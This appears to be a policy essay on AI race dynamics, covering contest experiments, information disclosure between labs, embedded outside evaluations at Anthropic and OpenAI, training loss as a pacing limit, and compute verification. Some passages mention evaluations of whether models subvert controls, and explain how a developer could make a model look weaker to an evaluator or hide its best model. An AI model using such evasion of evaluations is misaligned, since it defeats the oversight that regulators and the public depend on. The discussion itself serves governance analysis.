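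Some students earned $1.50 a point. Others competed in groups of five, in which the top scorer earned $2.50 a point and the bottom scorer $0.50. Some of these competitors learned nothing about the rest of their group, while others learned how many cards their rivals had been turning over, how their rivals had scored, or both.

Among students who were competing, those who saw some information about their rivals made about 1.3 more guesses than those who saw none (p = 0.013). They turned over roughly seven cards before each guess instead of eight. The effect was largest, at about 1.7 extra guesses, for students who saw both their rivals' methods and their scores. It was smaller and not statistically significant for students who saw only one of the two. Students who weren't competing did not become hastier when they saw what others were doing and, if anything, took slightly more care.

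This supports the view that seeing rivals makes competitors less careful, but the effect is modest. Being hasty in this game also hurt nobody else and improved a player's expected score, which is about 8.3 for turning over five cards each time and 6.7 for always turning over all 15. Perhaps students who saw their rivals just learned to play better, although that wouldn't explain why only the competing students sped up.

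Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied how much effort rivals make rather than how much care they take. They had 180 students bid in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams (about $5). Each student bid twice, the higher total won, and both students paid what they had bid. The experiment had four versions, which differed in what students learned between the two bids: the rival's exact first bid, only who was ahead, whether the rival had bid at least 5 dirhams, or whether the rival had bid at least 10. Total bids were almost the same in all four versions, at 7% to 9% more than the prize was worth.

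The amount of detail therefore didn't change how hard people competed on average, though it may have changed who competed. By the study's estimates, a student who had bid nothing at first, and saw that the rival had done the same, had about an 18% chance of bidding nothing again. That chance rose to nearly 50% if the rival had bid half the value of the prize. Small gaps discouraged hardly anyone, which fits the race models, where followers give up only when the lead is large. But students always learned something about their rivals, except in practice rounds that the study didn't use for comparison.

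Two experiments with public leaderboards included a version with no information, and Goel and colleagues describe their results as contrasting. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied a contest in which players pay for each attempt to find a better result before a deadline. Their theory predicts that a leaderboard can reduce the number of attempts, and their experimental results largely matched this prediction. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied data-prediction contests and point out that a leaderboard could make some players quit and others work harder.

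Differences in the prizes may explain part of the disagreement. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared contests that award a small prize every round with contests that award one large prize at the end. Players who were behind tried harder than the leaders when prizes were repeated, but were intimidated when there was only one. If AI companies think they are competing for customers year after year, news of a rival's lead should therefore make them work harder. If they think a single prize will decide the contest, a rival's large lead might discourage them. However, none of these contests involved a shared danger that players could reduce by trying less hard.

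In another group of experiments, players share interests but are not in a race. Fiala and Suetens, in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 71 studies of games in which players contribute to a common fund and 18 studies of games in which firms can cooperate to keep their prices high. When players saw what everyone else had earned, they contributed less to the fund, and firms cooperated less. Contributions tended to rise when players saw what everyone else had chosen.

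This is probably the most useful result here for AI companies, because it separates a rival's performance from its behavior. A leaderboard or a revenue figure resembles the earnings in these games, and a report of how much a company spends on safety resembles the choices. The result suggests that publishing information about companies' choices would do more to support cooperation. However, Brookins and colleagues found no such benefit when their students were competing. Students who saw only their rivals' methods became slightly hastier, if they changed at all.

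### The missing comparison

The missing experiment could adapt Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Both players would have to lose their earnings after a setback, so that one player's recklessness endangered the other. The experimenters would randomly assign each pair to see nothing about the rival, only its position, only its choices, or both. They would also randomize whether the pair started level or several steps apart. Players would then no longer be ahead just because they had been reckless, a problem that makes the existing results on position hard to interpret.

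In the existing game, a player who sees every choice can work out the rival's position by adding up the steps. Each step would therefore need a random component, so that players could learn how careful a rival was without learning exactly how far it had got.

The four views make different predictions about such a race:

- If knowledge of capabilities is dangerous, showing positions should lead to more unsafe steps in pairs that start level, and fewer in pairs that start far apart.
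- If openness is dangerous only when small leads are decisive, that increase should shrink when the leader merely has better odds of winning the prize.
- If slowing down requires seeing a rival's progress, showing choices should reduce unsafe steps, and showing them three rounds late should help less.
- If companies should share safety information and hide capabilities, players who see only choices should be the safest of all.

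Paying the players in this experiment would cost at most about £10,000. In the 2026 data, the share of unsafe steps had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across players. Detecting a difference of 10 points between two versions would therefore take about 90 players per version if partners behaved independently, and about 180 if they behaved identically. Four kinds of display and two starting positions make eight versions, so the experiment would need 720 to 1,440 players, each paid at most £7, as in the original.

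Having language models play instead of people would be cheaper. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tried this with the original game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, comparing seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe step 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices were unlike those of most people. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences into eleven types, the human players' sequences included all eleven, while those of most models included only a few.

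The models also reacted to different things. An opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano, and the gap between the players was the best predictor of that model's moves. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). But when the prompt gave it a risk-seeking character, it took them less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that reckless players are more likely to be in the lead.

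Changing the character in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe steps by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. Some models may not follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The results of a secrecy test with language models might therefore depend mostly on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Pham and colleagues showed every player the full state of the race, so they didn't test secrecy either.

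## Whether disclosure can be checked without helping rivals

In an experiment, the researchers decide what players see of one another, and the players can trust that information. An AI company usually has only its rivals' own reports, which are weak evidence because rivals have reasons to mislead. An outside inspector could check a company's progress, but a thorough check would also show the inspector how the company achieves it, which is what competitors would most like to know. Governments faced the same problem when they tried to limit weapons.

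### Why inspections can prevent agreements

Two states that both arm may end up much poorer and no safer than if neither had, so they should prefer an agreement to arm less. Such agreements are rare, and Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the risk that inspections create. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to be sure that the other is complying, but the same inspections can show where those forces are weak. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they reach no agreement.

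One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The organisations that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so United Nations inspectors had to investigate his bodyguards. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on these organisations, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed many of their sites. Iraq had little left to hide by then, but proving it meant exposing the regime to attack.

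An example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to each side, compared with an arms race. A side that secretly breaks it gains another 6 if inspectors miss the violation and loses 4 if they find it. If they find it with probability t, cheating has no expected benefit once 4t is at least 6(1 − t), so t has to be at least 0.6. Now suppose the inspected side loses c × t because inspections leak information. If c is 5, inspections at t = 0.6 take away 3, leaving each side a gain of 2. If c is 10, they take away 6, which is more than the agreement is worth, so both sides go back to arming even though neither wanted to cheat.

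For an AI company, c depends on what the inspector looks at and whom they tell. Testing whether a model deceives its users reveals little that would help a competitor build a similar model, while the details of a training method reveal a lot. Companies have tried to lower c by letting in outsiders who publish only part of what they see, and by publishing a score for how good a model is without revealing how they made it.

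### Disclosing only if the other side does

A company might also accept a leak if its rival accepted the same one. Suppose each of two companies gains 3 from seeing the other's progress and loses 2 from being seen. If both published, each would be better off by 1. But each avoids losing 2 by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. If each could make a binding promise to publish only if the other had made the same promise, neither would risk anything by promising, and both would publish.

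In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) prove a much more general result that covers information others could exploit. For example, a state that proves its army's strength might also expose the army's weak point. In their model, a party can make its disclosure depend on what the others have committed to do with the information. They show that such commitments can capture all the gains from cooperation without a mediator.

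The conditions are demanding. Each party must be able to make its commitment depend on the others' commitments, no party can break a commitment, and everything disclosed must be true. Each party must also expect, given its private information, to do at least as well as it would if it refused to take part and the others did all they could to limit its payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind programs that can read each other's code. Companies can't read each other's intentions, and they can break a promise to publish or publish something misleading.

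AI companies exchanged some information in late 2026 without binding promises. On November 22, OpenAI published its models' training loss, a measure of their progress. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures, "responding in kind", in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Competition for staff may give companies a reason to disclose before their rivals do. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This works only for practices that recruits know and care about, but openness is probably one.

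### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most thorough outside check of a company's pace so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

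Brinsa notes that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models, measured on well-specified tasks, were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
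| The same index, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The range is wide, from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic makes nearly three years of its old progress every year. METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

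The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting at a stronger case than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

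Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. That check would have come closer than anything else in the assessment to measuring a hidden action, and companies that wanted to slow down together would need something like it.

### What a rival, a regulator and the public can conclude

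A competitor can learn more from the published assessment than other readers because it can compare the findings with its own records. If its own research has sped up by only 1.3 times, it now knows that a faster pace is possible. It also knows that Anthropic didn't achieve that pace through faster growth in training compute, the method a rich competitor could most easily copy. So it would look at how Anthropic uses AI in its research, but the redactions hide those details.

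The headline may not have told competitors much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already given an estimate of about 1.7 in the document accompanying one of its Haiku models, and adding the newer internal models raised this to 1.9. Anthropic had also published an estimate in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a competitor can't check it or easily compare it with its own share.

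A competitor deciding whether to slow down learns from the assessment that Anthropic is moving fast, which is a reason to hurry. The assessment doesn't show how much Anthropic would spend on safety or whether Anthropic would keep a promise to slow down.

If a regulator could demand the unredacted version and similar evidence from other companies, it could tell whether Anthropic was unusual and wouldn't have to rely on METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company.

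The public has to trust METR, and there are some good reasons to. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so its finding did not just confirm its expectations. It has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the claim, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since, but found the evidence Anthropic had given inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

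METR needs companies to keep letting it in, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could make it lose access. One member of the team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person declined the offer, and METR had their work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the same conflict. Readers who can't see the evidence have to take these pressures into account, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

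### OpenAI's terms for evaluators

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI. The programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

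Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the pilot's terms. The table compares these two projects with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
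|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How fast research is going | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are |
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| What the company can redact | Anything not public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
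| Other limits | Anthropic dropped the check on computing power | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce will examine at least one internal model but can't publish its findings about that model. Outsiders will therefore learn only about models they can already use, though Transluce will also see raw records of those models' reasoning. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides management will read it.

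All three evaluators can tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers might then suspect bad news, as Grossman's buyers do when a box of apples has no label. But they can't be sure, because OpenAI may only be protecting a trade secret.

These rights have already been useful. On December 4, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports concerns that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. If the final report is reassuring, readers will at least know to ask what Apollo couldn't examine.

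None of the four projects measures how fast OpenAI is advancing. METR will study the systems that monitor OpenAI's models and misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI lets outsiders check its safety but publishes figures on its pace itself, whereas Anthropic let METR check its pace and then withheld much of the evidence. OpenAI's approach should leak less to competitors, since safety tests reveal little about how to build a stronger model, but Anthropic's is more relevant to a joint slowdown.

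A slowdown would also need evaluators with ongoing access to each company, because rivals would have to learn quickly if one sped up again. A six-week visit is too short for this. Anthropic came closer in October, when it gave six METR staff ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

### Training loss as a measure of pace

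A company could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing a number that tells competitors little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes training loss for this purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, which is split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" a probability of 0.5 and "chocolate" a probability of 0.2. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

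(2.30 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3 = 1.53.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call the loss *log-perplexity*. Raising e to the power of −1.53 gives 0.22, which is the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the three probabilities and is easier to interpret. The table converts the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) in the same way.

| OpenAI's models | Loss | Average probability given to the correct token |
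|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The differences look small partly because much of the test is easy. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and even a weak model can predict where many of the brackets go. A small difference in average loss can therefore reflect a large improvement on the difficult parts.

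Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan points out that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it could give an early warning. Unlike a count of computing power, loss also reflects better algorithms, which METR thinks are a large part of the acceleration. Disclosing it would not directly reveal what those algorithms are.

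Disclosure tells competitors where a company stands, and Pachocki admits this was a reason to hesitate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. A rival can do this calculation and plan around the answer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use their model to warn about this kind of information in a close race between bitter competitors.

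### What a limit on loss would miss

The seven-fold figure overstates how much OpenAI's progress has sped up, because loss makes the earlier rate look too slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI had learned to improve its models after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. This made GPT-5.2 far more capable, but loss missed nearly all of that progress.

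Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which other parts of a pacing agreement would have to make up for. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Companies that agreed to limit only loss could comply and put their effort into everything that comes after pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much that would matter. He measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 downloadable reasoning models, then fitted an equation that uses loss and release date to predict each reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have continued with loss held fixed.

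If the result applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That might still be worthwhile, since it would give safety researchers two years to do what they now have to do in one. But Ivanov isn't sure the result does apply to them, and a limit would push companies to work harder on the later stages of training, so it would probably slow them by less than half.

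The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly reflects how the company measured loss, because newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov's result makes this somewhat less likely, because it was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

### Whether a rival could check either curve

Anthropic and OpenAI can't currently verify each other's self-reported curves, because OpenAI's test text comes from its private code and neither company gives the other its pretrained models.

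The companies' reported losses may not be comparable even if both companies report honestly. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, and the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 200 for each. One model splits the file into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80. The other splits it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give 0.20 for both. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

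A trusted evaluator could do all of this without learning how either company trains its models. It would write or collect new text that could not have been in the training data, run each company's model on it inside that company, and publish one number per model. This inspection would be much less intrusive than METR's study of Anthropic and would greatly lower c in the arms control example, although competitors would still learn who was ahead.

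The main weakness of such a test is that it can prove only that a model is good. A company can easily fake a high loss on new text but not a low one, because a low loss requires the model to predict the text. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. A company under a limit would want to look less capable than it is, and could do so with something less obvious than a missing letter. It could also show the evaluator a weaker model and hide its best one.

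So verified loss would be more useful for impressing investors than for enforcing a slowdown. To enforce a slowdown, an evaluator would also have to know that it had seen every large training run, which means checking how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic dropped that check from METR's assessment.

### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require companies to tell governments more than they tell the public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on new frontier models at release. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, became very similar to SB 53 after negotiations between the governor and legislators. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general models, who can meet them by following a voluntary code of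 practice from July 2025.

| | Models used only inside the company | Trade secrets | Who receives more than the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The company can remove them from what it publishes, but has to explain the removal and keep the full text for five years | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
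| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's approach | Close to California's approach | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Covered mainly if the company intends to put the model on the European market | The company can leave them out of published summaries | The EU's AI Office, which receives full reports |

California's rule on internal use is the most relevant to private information because it covers models that competitors don't know about. Companies normally send the state summaries every three months, and these are exempt from public-records requests, so the state can learn of a danger without alerting rivals. But the summaries cover only what the company has chosen to assess, so the state would not necessarily see the kind of evidence that METR saw.

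The definition of a frontier model may also be out of date. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Depending on how regulators count operations, the law's reporting rules for new frontier models might not cover them. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are risky enough for its strictest duties, so its rules would cover more of them.

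The American laws don't require an outside evaluator to confirm what a company reports, while the EU code usually asks for independent testing before a release. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes such statements more credible. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company that spends billions on computing power might gain far more from a lie.

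Under these laws, competitors receive only what is made public. This protects trade secrets, but it also means a regulator can know that two companies are both being careful while each still fears that the other isn't. The regulator could reassure them, but only if it had looked closely enough to judge and they trusted its judgement.

### What the White House accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

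The common deadline may be the most useful part. A company reluctant to be the only one letting auditors in has less to lose if its competitors do so in the same month, as in the example of promises to publish. Common standards could also make the audits comparable. But nothing binds the companies in the way DiGiovanni and Clifton's result requires, and some auditors may get much more access than others. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its restricted pilots as fulfilling the accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

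### Verification between states

Governments that distrust each other can't rely on a shared regulator or on an evaluator like METR. To check compliance with the first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mostly on satellites. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. It didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites couldn't see, and both sides went on to add more.

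The AI equivalent of a launcher is a data centre. The largest ones use as much power as a city, so satellites and electricity records can reveal them. Inspectors could count the chips inside without seeing any code. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) also suggests having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. An inspector could later repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the recorded training produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a country couldn't train a forbidden model on chips that nobody knew about.

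The inspected country would want to stop the inspector from copying its models. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem by developing equipment to examine secret nuclear weapons components. The equipment would measure an object behind a barrier and show only a green or red light. It never became part of a treaty. An AI version could run a test on a sealed computer and report only whether a training run had stayed within an agreed limit. Both countries would have to trust the computer, which is hard when each suspects the other of tampering with it.

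As of 2026, no agreement between states uses a system like Shavit's for AI. Such a system could show that the chips at known sites had not carried out a pretraining run above a certain size. Reinforcement learning would be harder to monitor, because the model spends much of it generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers from the outside. Smuggled chips at a small hidden site would be even harder to monitor.

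A limit on computing power would also do nothing about better algorithms, which Kaplan thinks have contributed most to recent progress. Algorithms are harder for inspectors to check than computing power, just as the warheads on each missile are harder to count than the missiles. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a country could keep to the limit and still train a model that would have needed three times as much computing power the year before.
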